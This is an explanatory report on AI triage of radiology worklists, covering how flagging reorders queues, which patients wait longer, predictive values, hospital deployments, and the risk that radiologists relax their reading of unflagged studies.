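# Over-reliance on AI triage of radiology worklists when the AI's confidence is not shown

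## How does AI triage change a radiologist's worklist?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and computed tomography (CT) scans. In most hospitals they work from a worklist, a queue of imaging studies to be read and reported. A study is one imaging examination of one patient, such as a head CT, and can contain many images. AI triage is software that analyses studies before a radiologist opens them and flags which to read first. It looks for findings where minutes or hours matter, such as bleeding inside the skull, a blocked artery in the brain, a clot in the lungs or air trapped around a collapsed lung.

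*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a mathematical analysis by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the usual practice without AI triage as first in, first out. Radiologists read studies in order of arrival and break off when a physician asks for an immediate reading of an emergency. Departments often sort more finely, for instance by the urgency that the referring doctor chose. In a first-in, first-out queue, a scan requested as routine waits behind every study that came in earlier, even if it shows a fresh bleed.

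AI triage works on those routine studies. In Thompson and colleagues' model, emergencies keep their priority and the software never analyses them. The AI divides the remaining queue into two groups, and radiologists read all the studies it flagged before any it did not. Within each group, they read studies in order of arrival.

Figures for 2026 suggest that AI is widely used, but none measures triage separately. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of departments responding to a US national survey used AI, mostly for stroke. Some stroke software measures damaged tissue and does no triage, so the share with a triage tool may be lower. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of four commercial stroke platforms, describes them as most useful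 for triage, ordering the work and providing a safety net, especially at busy sites and during on-call hours when specialists are scarce. Regulatory counts are a less direct measure of use, because an authorization does not show that any hospital uses the device. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 US authorizations up to June 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. That total includes scanners with built-in AI and successive versions of the same product.

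AI triage has been adopted ahead of the strongest kind of evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026) found no prospective, randomized, multi-site trial of AI worklist prioritization. They describe the tools as "approaching early clinical deployment", which seems inconsistent with the survey.

### One head CT, from scanner to worklist

In a hypothetical case with invented scores and queue positions, a 70-year-old woman comes to hospital with a headache after a fall. She is alert, and her doctor requests a head CT without marking it as an emergency. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's image archive, her study joins the worklist in fifteenth place, and the triage software receives a copy of the images.

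The software analyzes the images with a neural network trained on earlier scans. For one head CT product, experienced radiologists supplied the answers used in training, according to Innolitics, a medical-device software firm that republishes regulatory documents. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, which tests a head CT product on outside data, reports that such tools need only seconds and that an alert can reach a physician before any radiologist has looked at the scan.

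The network outputs a score from 0 to 1, say 0.62. A higher score means a closer match to the scans with bleeding on which the network trained. If the score is above a set threshold, the software flags the study for a suspected urgent finding. With a threshold of 0.50, it flags the woman's study and moves it from fifteenth place to second, behind a study it flagged earlier. A radiologist soon opens her study, looks for bleeding and everything else a head CT can show, and writes the report.

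If the same scan had scored 0.48, it would have been an unflagged study, meaning one that the AI analysed but did not flag. It would have started in fifteenth place, and any flagged study that arrived later would have gone ahead of it.

### Reordering, alerting, marking and removing

In the woman's case the software reordered the worklist, which is active reprioritization. Under passive notification the software shows an alert but leaves the order unchanged, so a radiologist has to notice the alert and decide to open the study early. US regulators call both approaches computer-aided triage and notification (CADt). The regulation that Innolitics reproduces describes software that helps to prioritize images and notifies a designated list of clinicians. According to the *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* for brain haemorrhage, the FDA's product code for this software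 also covers both tools that prioritize cases and tools that notify clinicians.

Thompson and colleagues treat active reprioritization and passive alerts alike because they assume in their model that the radiologist stops reading the current study as soon as a flagged one arrives. They acknowledge that some radiologists prefer to finish the current study first. With active reprioritization, the flagged study is then next in line. A passive alert saves time for flagged patients, and delays others, only to the extent that someone acts on it.

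Triage also differs from software that marks lesions and from software that takes studies away from human readers. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a narrative review by Kocak and Renato Cuocolo (2026), ranks eight ways of working by how much the AI does on its own. Software that marks suspicious areas or shows scores while the radiologist reads ranks low. Triage ranks "moderate to high", even though a radiologist still makes the primary interpretation of every study. This is likely because a new reading order takes effect before anyone has looked at the images, whereas a reader can ignore a mark on an image.

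Kocak places software that finalizes apparently normal studies by itself one step above triage. Radiologists then read only the uncertain and positive studies and audit a sample of the rest, so they may never see a finding that the AI misses. When triage software misses a finding, a radiologist still reads the study, but when and how carefully are open questions.

### What a flag leaves out

Suppose three more head CTs arrive with scores of 0.02, 0.48 and 0.97. With a threshold of 0.50, only the third is flagged. On the worklist, the scan at 0.48 looks the same as the one at 0.02, and the scan at 0.97 looks the same as the woman's at 0.62. A flag shows which side of the threshold a score fell on, but not how far from it. It also exaggerates small differences, since scores of 0.48 and 0.52 are almost the same but only the second is flagged.

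AI triage tools often produce a confidence score even when the worklist doesn't show it. *Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care*, another narrative review, describes haemorrhage detection on head CT with confidence scores that flag possible false positives and false negatives. Confidence here means the model's stated probability that a finding is present, or another measure of how likely its output is to be right. A raw score of 0.48 means a 48% chance of bleeding only if about 48 in 100 scans with that score contain a bleed.

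The absence of a flag is even more ambiguous. If the worklist shows only positive flags, an unflagged study may have scored near zero or just under the threshold, or the software may never have processed it. Some products show an indicator instead of an empty space. One pulmonary embolism tool, for example, has a grey indicator as well as an orange alert, but the colour does not give the score either.

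A flag usually concerns one finding or a few. Several triage products in FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, are named after the single condition they detect. Rapid Obstructive Hydrocephalus is for a dangerous build-up of fluid in the brain, syngo.CT LVO Detection for the blockage of a large brain artery, and JLK-SDH for bleeding between the brain and its outer covering. Others, such as Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, have a broader label. If a hospital runs only a haemorrhage tool, an unflagged head CT scored below the threshold for haemorrhage, but the patient may still have a tumour or a skull fracture. The software can even move a less urgent scan ahead of a more urgent one, when it flags a small bleed that the doctors already know about and has no detector for another patient's emergency.

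### How often is a flag right?

This worked example uses the values that Thompson and colleagues assumed to illustrate their model. Of 1,000 non-emergency studies, 100 contain the finding that the AI looks for, a prevalence of 10%. The AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| Unflagged | 5 | 801 | 806 |
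| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of studies with the finding that the AI flags, here 95 of 100. The other five are false negatives. Specificity is the share of studies without the finding that the AI leaves unflagged, here 801 of 900, and the remaining 99 are false positives. The flagged share of the whole worklist follows from the three assumed values:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)
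= 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.11 = 0.194

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for studies known to contain the finding and studies known to be free of it. A radiologist reading a worklist knows only whether a study is flagged, so the useful measures are the predictive values. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged studies that contain the finding, is 49% (95 of 194), so about half of the flags are false alarms. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged studies that are free of the finding, is 99.4% (801 of 806).

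The five missed patients can look like a serious problem, because they are 5% of everyone who has the finding, or a negligible one, because they are 0.6% of the unflagged studies (about one in 161). A radiologist who reads unflagged studies all day will rarely see a case that contradicts the assumption that no flag means no finding.

Predictive values also depend on how common the finding is. If only 20 of the 1,000 studies contained it, the same software would flag 19 of them along with about 108 others. The positive predictive value would fall from 49% to about 15%, while only one of roughly 873 unflagged studies would contain the finding. El Rai and colleagues warn of this effect when developers train a model on a population with much disease and a hospital then uses it where disease is rarer. They conclude that the threshold needs recalibration in such settings. In the earlier example,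 a lower threshold would catch some of the five missed patients but add false alarms from among the 900 studies without the finding, and a higher one would do the reverse.

The 0.6% is also an average, and the chance of a missed finding varies among the 806 unflagged studies. If the model ranks studies well, most of the five missed findings should have scores just below the threshold, and seeing those scores could alert the radiologist. But a model can also give a score of 0.03 to a scan with a real bleed, and showing that score would make the error more persuasive.

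### One-way triage and its two risks

Kocak describes triage as a "one-way interaction" in which radiologists typically see the AI's output before they review the images. The benefits the review lists are potentially faster reporting of urgent findings and better focus on high-risk cases. The main risk it lists is over-reliance on the flags, "particularly when AI confidence is not transparently communicated". Over-reliance means giving an AI output more weight than its accuracy on the case warrants. Radiologists may also pay too little attention to the studies that the AI leaves low on the list. These are experts' warnings in a review that did not search the literature systematically or estimate how often either problem occurs.

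The word "particularly" implies that a one-way tool can still send a confidence with its output. Under the stricter sense of one-way triage, the software sends the worklist only a priority, with no measure of its certainty and no exchange with the radiologist about the case. Kocak recommends that clinical AI should show calibrated confidence, so that radiologists can look hardest at the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. For triage, this would have to include unflagged studies, since some of them score just below the threshold for flagging. The worklist could also use this information to place a study scored 0.48 ahead of one scored 0.02.

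The five missed patients in the example face two separate risks. First, their scans may be read later. When the AI moves 194 studies forward, the other 806 fall back, and a scan showing a bleed among them may wait longer than it would have in order of arrival, even if every radiologist reads perfectly. Second, the radiologist may take the missing flag as reassurance and search the images less thoroughly. This can happen even when the order of the list doesn't change, so passive notification carries this risk too. Both risks also apply to any patients among the 801 correctly unflagged studies who have an urgent condition that the software wasn't built to find.

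## Which patients wait longer when AI reorders the list?

Reordering a worklist changes who waits, but it doesn't add radiologists or hours. When the software moved the woman with the head CT from fifteenth place to second, thirteen other studies each dropped back one place. If every study takes ten minutes to read, she waits 130 minutes less and the other thirteen patients each wait ten minutes more.

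On a real worklist, studies keep arriving while the radiologist reads, so a patient near the bottom can be pushed back many times. Estimating how much longer unflagged patients wait requires a model of the queue.

### The queueing model

Queueing theory is the mathematics of waiting lines. In the model that Thompson and colleagues built, radiologists are the servers and imaging studies are the customers. Studies arrive at random, at an average rate λ, and the AI splits them into two streams:

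flagged arrivals = flagged share × λ
unflagged arrivals = (1 − flagged share) × λ

In the 1,000-study example, the flagged share was 0.194.

Patients who have the finding end up in both streams, so their mean wait is a weighted average:

mean wait with the finding = sensitivity × flagged wait + (1 − sensitivity) × unflagged wait

The second term covers the false negatives. At a sensitivity of 95%, its weight is only 5%, so even a long delay for those patients has little effect on the average. A hospital can therefore report a short mean wait for all patients with a bleed even when a few of them wait much longer.

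Waiting times depend on traffic intensity, ρ, which is the amount of reading work that arrives divided by the amount the radiologists can do. At a traffic intensity of 0.8, a lone radiologist is busy 80% of the time. If reads average ten minutes, a new study arrives every 12.5 minutes on average. A queue still forms because arrivals and reading times vary, so studies bunch up.

The waits below were calculated for this report using textbook queueing formulas, not taken from the paper. The calculations assume one radiologist, an average reading time of ten minutes, a traffic intensity of 0.8, no separate emergencies, and a radiologist who breaks off at once when a flagged study arrives. The traffic intensity from flagged studies alone is 0.194 × 0.8 = 0.155.

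without AI: 10 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 40 minutes
flagged: 10 × 0.155 / (1 − 0.155) = 1.8 minutes
unflagged: 10 / [(1 − 0.155) × (1 − 0.8)] − 10 = 49 minutes

The wait for unflagged patients includes time lost to interruptions after reading has begun. Patients with the finding now wait 4.2 minutes on average (0.95 × 1.8 + 0.05 × 49), down from 40. The 5% whom the software misses wait 49 minutes, nine more than they would have without AI.

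The mean wait across all 1,000 studies stays at 40 minutes. The 194 flagged studies are each read about 38 minutes sooner and the 806 unflagged studies about nine minutes later, so roughly 7,400 minutes of waiting shift from the first group to the second. Slightly more than half of the time saved goes to the 99 false alarms, whose patients don't need an earlier read.

Patients with the finding thus save about 36 minutes, which agrees with the paper's summary plot for nearly the same software. In the text, Thompson and colleagues describe the saving at this traffic level as "about an hour", but that cannot follow from these assumptions because the wait is only 40 minutes. Saving an hour would need a traffic intensity of about 0.87.

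### What makes the delay larger

The same formulas, with the same software and ten-minute reads, give very different results as the department gets busier. All waits are in minutes.

| Traffic intensity | Wait without AI | Wait if flagged | Wait if unflagged | Extra wait if unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 1.8 | 49 | 9 |
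| 0.9 | 90 | 2.1 | 111 | 21 |

AI triage barely changes waits in a quiet clinic, but in a crowded one it saves a flagged patient an hour and a half and adds 21 minutes to an unflagged patient's already long wait. Thompson and colleagues also conclude that triage saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments, and that it saves less with two radiologists than with one. Emergencies that override the AI make little difference, even when they account for half of all studies, probably because they delay everyone by about the same amount with or without AI.

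The share of studies flagged matters as much as the traffic. If the software flagged half of all studies at a traffic intensity of 0.8, flagged patients would wait 6.7 minutes on average and unflagged patients 73, while the overall mean would stay at 40. A hospital could reach that share by lowering the threshold or running several detectors on one list. Flagged patients would then wait longer than if fewer studies were flagged, and unflagged patients would wait almost twice as long as before.

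Radiologists' habit of finishing the study they are reading before turning to a flagged one slightly reduces the effect of reordering on waiting times. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the FDA model to include this habit. In the worked example, flagged patients then wait about 9.5 minutes and unflagged patients about 47.

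Gains and losses in waiting time balance exactly only if flagged and unflagged studies take equally long to read. If the flagged ones take longer, reading them first raises the overall mean wait, just as one full trolley at the front of a supermarket queue holds up several people with baskets.

Judged by average waits alone, triage still does much more good than harm. Thompson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of stroke in which treating patients 15 minutes sooner left 3.9% of them less disabled. Suppose the finding in the example were a blocked brain artery, and every minute saved in reading brought treatment a minute closer. The 95 flagged patients would then gain roughly nine better outcomes between them, and the five missed patients would lose about a tenth of one. This is a long linear extrapolation, but the gain is so much larger than the loss that a more careful calculation would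 be unlikely to reverse the result. The harder cases are patients with a different emergency and the few who wait far longer than average.

### Urgent conditions without a detector

A patient with an emergency the software was not built to find waits as long as other unflagged patients, unless a false alarm moves the scan up. In the worked example, that wait averages 44 minutes instead of 40.

According to Mastrianni and colleagues, earlier work concentrated on patients with the target disease and neglected delays to people with other urgent conditions. Their first experiment includes two kinds of stroke patient. An AI detects blocked large arteries on CT angiograms, scans taken with contrast dye in the vessels. There is no AI to detect subdural haemorrhage, bleeding between the brain and its outer covering, which radiologists diagnose on plain head CT. One radiologist reads both kinds of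 scan, taking 30 minutes over each, at a traffic intensity of 0.8.

Mastrianni and colleagues then lowered the AI's threshold step by step. Patients with a blocked artery saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the angiograms without a blockage. At that point, patients with subdural haemorrhage waited up to about 15 minutes longer than without AI. Further false alarms reduced the saving for blocked arteries and pushed the delay for subdural haemorrhage towards 50 minutes. The textbook formulas give a similar delay, 47 minutes, if the software flags every angiogram. Setting the threshold too low can therefore make both groups wait longer than they would at a higher threshold. At a typical threshold, however, patients with blocked arteries gained more than the others lost at every traffic level tested.

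Adding a second detector, for subdural haemorrhage, helps patients with that condition but not those whose condition still has no detector. In another scenario, Mastrianni and colleagues add patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain's surface, for which the simulated hospital has no detector. Most of these patients would fall to the lowest priority, except those the subdural detector flags by mistake.

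Hospitals with several tools must also choose between grouping all flagged studies together and ranking them by condition. Ranking generally saves more time for patients with the most urgent condition, but patients with other time-sensitive conditions lower on the list wait longer. More than 87 triage devices had FDA clearance when the research was written, so hospitals face this choice in practice.

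### The longest waits: a simulation from Hamburg

An average waiting time can hide very long waits for some patients. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) examined the longest waits as well as the average ones in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They timed 1,408 chest X-ray examinations at the university hospital in Hamburg over two separate weeks, and had a radiologist label 600 more to learn how common each finding was. They used these data to simulate 11,000 days and about a million X-rays.

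The AI looked for eight findings, which two radiologists had ranked by urgency, with pneumothorax (air trapped around a collapsed lung) first. The simulated worklist ordered the X-rays by the findings the AI predicted and put apparently normal ones at the end. The hospital mostly treats inpatients, and only 31% of its chest X-rays were normal.

The team compared first in, first out with four alternatives. The first used a strict threshold, at which the AI had 5% false positives and missed 18% of pneumothoraces. The second used a lenient threshold, which reduced missed pneumothoraces to 5% but raised false positives for pneumothorax to 20%. The third kept the strict threshold but moved any X-ray that had waited for a set maximum time to the front of the list. The fourth used a hypothetical AI that made no mistakes. The table gives mean and maximum turnaround times in minutes.

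| Finding | First in, first out | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold | Strict, with cap | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80 / 890 | 36 / 1,178 | 37 / 1,293 | 39 / 979 | 30 / 320 |
| Congestion | 81 / 916 | 45 / 2,018 | 50 / 1,877 | 48 / 1,357 | 35 / 510 |
| Pleural effusion | 81 / 932 | 55 / 2,144 | 64 / 2,120 | 53 / 1,357 | 45 / 1,016 |
| Mass | 81 / 902 | 64 / 1,556 | 71 / 1,729 | 63 / 1,320 | 53 / 1,301 |
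| Normal | 80 / 940 | 114 / 2,093 | 102 / 2,094 | 114 / 1,412 | 132 / 2,087 |

For pneumothorax, the strict threshold cut the mean wait from 80 minutes to 36, close to the 30 minutes with a perfect AI. But the longest wait rose from just under 15 hours to almost 20, whereas with a perfect AI it fell to a little over five. The long waits for the most urgent findings therefore come from the AI missing them. Less urgent findings can also wait longer because of their rank. For a mass, the longest wait rose from 15.0 to 21.7 hours even with a perfect AI, because more urgent findings kept arriving.

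The result for the lenient threshold is the least intuitive. The AI missed far fewer pneumothoraces, but the longest wait became slightly longer, at 1,293 minutes. A likely reason is that the extra false alarms all go ahead of the few findings that the AI still misses, so lowering the threshold means fewer forgotten patients in a deeper hole. The maximum is also a single worst case among tens of thousands of simulated pneumothoraces, and small differences between maxima mean little. (The paper's abstract sets the 1,293-minute maximum beside the strict threshold's mean of 35.6 minutes, although the two come from different simulations.)

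The cap cut the longest wait for pneumothorax from 1,178 to 979 minutes and added only three minutes to the mean. For congestion and pleural effusion, the longest wait fell by about a third or more, to 1,357 minutes. The capped maximum was still 10% longer than without AI for pneumothorax and nearly 50% longer for congestion, although Baltruschat and colleagues conclude that AI can reduce the average wait while keeping the maximum as short as under first in, first out. The longest waits may have stayed high partly because many X-rays reach the limit during the same busy period and then queue behind one another at the front of the list.

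The simulated radiologists also cleared the whole list once every 24 hours, which limited how long any X-ray could wait. In a hospital that carries a backlog from day to day, an X-ray at the end of the list could wait much longer if there is no cap on waiting time. How a hospital should set a cap and check that it works depends partly on local staffing.

The simulation gives no separate average wait for patients whose pneumothorax (collapsed lung) the AI missed. Many of them may still have had reasonably short waits, because the AI could move them up the list for fluid around the lung.

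### What hospitals have measured

The broadest summary of real deployments is a review by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies of AI triage, which Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*. Software that reordered the list cut report turnaround time by 43.7%, while software that only sent a notification cut it by 7.6%. The larger effect of reordering is unsurprising, but the size of the gap is harder to trust. Hospitals that let software reorder their lists may differ in other ways from those that used only alerts, and Yi and colleagues elsewhere present the 43.7% as an upper figure for "some settings". The figure also can't describe all patients unless the radiologists read faster too, because reordering alone leaves the overall mean about the same.

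Most of the detailed evidence concerns pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, which radiologists diagnose with a CT pulmonary angiogram. Kiran Batra and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center introduced software that moved scans with suspected clots to the top of the list. They compared six months before the change (October 2018 to March 2019) with the same six months a year later (Medical Xpress, 2023). There were 1,166 scans in the first period and 1,335 in the second, and the tool moved 12.7% of scans to the top, according to Health Imaging's *AI work list prioritization tool significantly decreases PE turnaround times*.

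Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2023) reports that mean turnaround time for scans that showed a clot fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Nearly all of the saving came from a shorter wait before reading, which fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes, while the reading itself took as long as before. The abstract, which the triage software maker Aidoc reprints, gives a 95% confidence interval for the saving of 0.6 to 26 minutes, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate.

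During regular hours, the wait fell only for scans that doctors had requested as routine, from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes. Urgent requests were presumably already near the front of the list. The software therefore helped most when the referring doctor had not suspected an emergency, as with the woman and her headache.

#### Busy hours and quiet hours in Chicago

Hospitals elsewhere have had mixed results with similar software, and Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025) tried to find out why in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*. They compared CT pulmonary angiograms from before and after the University of Chicago introduced an Aidoc triage tool (4,694 before, 6,558 after). For patients with a clot, mean turnaround time during working hours fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a reduction of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell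 from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The team then entered the department's own arrival rates and reading times into QuCAD, the software version of the FDA's queueing model. It predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes outside them. Counting all types of study, a new one arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes outside them. With three radiologists, those rates give traffic intensities of about 0.95, which is close to overload, and 0.64, which leaves time to spare.

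The agreement between model and hospital is encouraging, but it depends on how many radiologists were on duty, which the team could not determine from the timestamps. The department's radiologists said there were usually three or four. The model matches the hospital's data with three, but with four it predicts almost no saving in working hours. The team also had to discard 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, nearly a third, because the reports appeared to precede the scans. Staff had typed the scan times by hand, so some of the times that looked plausible may also be wrong.

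The Chicago data also suggest that AI triage can add very little to other patients' waits. The radiologists who read these angiograms also read many other kinds of study, and angiograms with a clot made up only 0.3% of their lists. Counting false alarms, the tool would have flagged about 0.5% of all studies. If one study in 200 is read half an hour sooner, the other 199 wait an average of about nine seconds longer, or slightly more because scans with clots took longer to read. This figure is again a calculation made for this report, not a measurement. A narrow detector on a mixed list is very different from the Hamburg simulation, where the AI sorted every X-ray and most of them were abnormal.

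#### Deployments without a clear benefit

Thompson, Fergus and colleagues summarize earlier deployments, including two in which the time saved was not statistically significant. Schmuelling and colleagues found a mean saving of seven minutes for pulmonary embolism (p = 0.911), and Rothenberg and colleagues saw mean turnaround time drop from 52.1 to 44.0 minutes (p = 0.11).

AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?* appears to cover the same evaluation. The wait for scans with a clot fell by about half, from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes, but a shorter wait does not guarantee an earlier report. Interpretation took 31.9 minutes with AI and 27.7 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The extra time would have used up some of the gain.

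Passive alerts also have a weak record here. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* covers a study by Li and colleagues of a tool that showed radiologists a pop-up message when it detected a possible clot. They compared 484 emergency patients from before and after the tool's introduction and found no improvement in efficiency or outcomes. All the patients had an embolism of high or intermediate-high risk, so their doctors may well have been pressing for a quick reading anyway. The later period, 2020 to 2022, also coincided with the pandemic.

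Results vary most for incidental embolism, a clot found on a scan ordered for another reason. Topff and colleagues reported that median turnaround time fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148. Savage and colleagues found no significant change. The queueing model suggests a possible explanation, which is that moving a scan up the list saves more time where routine scans wait for days than where radiologists read them promptly, but nobody has tested this at these two hospitals.

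#### When every patient seems to gain

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Singapore in which eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays from an AI-ordered list. Median turnaround time fell from 676 minutes to 56. It fell from 563 minutes to 19 for the 28 X-rays that the AI classed as critical, and from 672 to 64 for those it classed as normal.

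If the list had only been reordered, the normal X-rays should have waited longer. They were reported ten hours sooner because the second session also used a tool that drafted the reports. Median reading time fell from two minutes to about half a minute, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Sridharan and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of reordering from that of the drafted reports. They also measured turnaround from the start of the reporting session, not from the scan, so the figures are not patients' actual waits. The unaided session always came first, during routine work, while the second used a saved set of X-rays.

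The gap within the second session, 19 minutes for critical X-rays against 64 for normal ones, does look like an effect of triage. In the first session the groups did not differ significantly. Faster reporting can clearly make up for the delay that reordering causes if it does not reduce accuracy, but this trial did not assess accuracy. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that departments with fewer radiologists might choose to leave the normal group until later. Those patients would then wait longer.

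The difference in waiting time between flagged and unflagged scans can overstate how much time AI triage saves. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes one of the first live tests of AI triage, at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. For three months, the software upgraded routine head CTs to the highest priority if it suspected a bleed. A later review, *Machine Learning Applications in the Neuro ICU*, reports that the software cut median time to diagnosis from 512 minutes to 19, but those figures compare scans that stayed routine with scans that were upgraded. The gap between them includes any extra wait for the routine scans as well as the time saved on the upgraded ones. In the worked example, flagged patients save 38 minutes, but the gap between the groups is 47.

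### Missing measurements

Randomized trials would settle much of this, but El Rai and colleagues found no multi-site trials. Sridharan and colleagues cite two randomized trials of related uses. Hwang and colleagues tested AI-assisted reading of chest X-rays in emergency departments and found no significant difference in efficiency. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues studied software that detects blocked brain arteries and measured time to treatment for the resulting strokes. Neither trial examined the effect on patients further down the list.

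Studies of live triage usually report waits for patients who turned out to have the target finding. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues limited every aim of their Chicago study to scans with a clot. Only the Singapore and Geisinger tests give a figure for patients the AI left at lower priority, and neither can show whether reordering made those patients wait longer. None of the hospital figures above separates false negatives from other cases, so the evidence that patients the AI missed wait longer comes from models and simulations.

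The Chicago results offer indirect evidence about patients whose clots the software missed, perhaps 9% of those with a clot if it performed as well as in its FDA application. The turnaround times for scans with a clot include these patients, so if they had waited very long, they would appear among the longest waits. In working hours, 2.5% of patients with a clot had turnaround times above 425 minutes before the tool arrived, and 2.5% had times above 199 minutes afterward. Outside working hours, that threshold rose slightly, from 175 to 186 minutes. This is some reassurance against waits on the scale of the Hamburg simulation, at least for a narrow detector on a long mixed list. However, the results come from one hospital, and staffing or scheduling could also have changed between the two periods.

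A hospital could check this directly by comparing the waits of patients whose finding the software missed with those of similar patients from before the software arrived. This would need no new equipment, because the triage software records which studies it flagged, the final reports show who had the finding, and the image archive holds the times. Gathering enough cases would take a long time, though, because 1,000 scans yield only five at the rates in the worked example.

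## Do radiologists look less carefully at unflagged studies?

The waiting times calculated so far are based on the assumption that radiologists read a study equally well whether they reach it late or promptly. If the lack of a flag reassures the radiologist, a patient whose bleed the software missed could wait longer and then have the radiologist miss it too.

There are good reasons to expect radiologists to look less carefully at unflagged studies, but there is little direct evidence from triage. Most of the experiments used detection aids, which mark suspicious areas while the radiologist reads. Most also used test sets with far more disease and AI errors than a hospital would see. The only large body of data from a triage tool in daily use is poorly suited to detecting the effect.

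### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert prompts, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. The distinction goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which found that people used a warning system less than optimally whether or not its information was valid. Meyer later based a general account of warnings on this distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

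Compliance means opening a flagged study early and looking hard for the bleed, while reliance means taking less care over an unflagged study. A rational radiologist's compliance should depend on the software's positive predictive value, and their reliance on its negative predictive value. In the 1,000-study example these were 49% and 99.4%, so a radiologist who knew the software's record would expect about half the flags to be false and almost all the unflagged studies to have no bleed.

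In practice, users' compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well without one) are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In experiments they published a year later, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance. Software that often flags healthy patients might therefore make radiologists distrust it and read unflagged studies more carefully.

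Radiologists also get much better feedback about false alarms than about misses. They discover a false alarm as soon as they open the scan and see no bleed, but they learn of a miss only if somebody finds the bleed, and a radiologist who has relaxed is less likely to find it. Experience should therefore correct excessive compliance with flags faster than excessive reliance on their absence.

### Rare findings are easier to miss

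Radiologists could miss more in unflagged studies even if they gave no thought to the AI. People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This may happen because searchers give up sooner when they seldom find anything, or because they want stronger evidence before calling something a target. Jeremy Wolfe, a professor of ophthalmology and radiology at Harvard Medical School, raised the effect in comments on mammography triage reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

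Triage divides one worklist into two groups with very different prevalence. In the example, about half of the flagged studies contain the finding. After reading those, the radiologist turns to 806 unflagged studies, only five of which contain it. The effect should be weaker when unflagged head CTs are scattered among chest X-rays and abdominal scans, or when passive notification leaves flagged and unflagged studies mixed together.

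*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found that radiologists recalled more women, both with and without cancer, when cancer was common among the cases they read. The study used screening mammograms from 758 Swedish women, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy ones. When three other radiologists reread the images without AI, they recalled 81% of the women with cancer but cleared only 67% of the healthy ones.

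Nobody had told the three rereaders how common cancer was in the set. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the rereaders gradually noticed and shifted their standard without meaning to. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because a recall in an experiment doesn't frighten a real patient or cost anything. Still, the rereaders found more cancers even though, unlike the original radiologists, they didn't know about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

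In screening, triage changes prevalence much less than this. Wolfe gave the example of a population where 0.4% of women have cancer. Removing half of the mammograms could at most double the prevalence to 0.8% in the remainder. He wondered whether radiologists would behave as if the increase were much larger. With unflagged studies, they may likewise behave as if prevalence had fallen more than it has, because they have a general sense that the software has cleared those studies.

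### How much relaxation is reasonable?

It is rational to look somewhat less carefully for the finding that the software detects when a study is unflagged, because the lack of a flag lowers the probability of that finding from 10% to 0.6%. A radiologist with a long queue could sensibly spend less time looking for a bleed in an unflagged study and more time on patients at higher risk.

The cases that software misses tend to be hard for people too. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran an open-source model called Mirai on 114,229 screening mammograms that radiologists had already read in ordinary practice. Of the 864 women with cancer, 641 scored above a threshold of 0.20 and 223 did not. Radiologists had missed 10% of the cancers above the threshold and 37% of those below it. Some of the missed cancers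 below the threshold may not have been visible at all. Finding the rest would take an unusually careful search, but radiologists have the most reason to relax when a study is unflagged.

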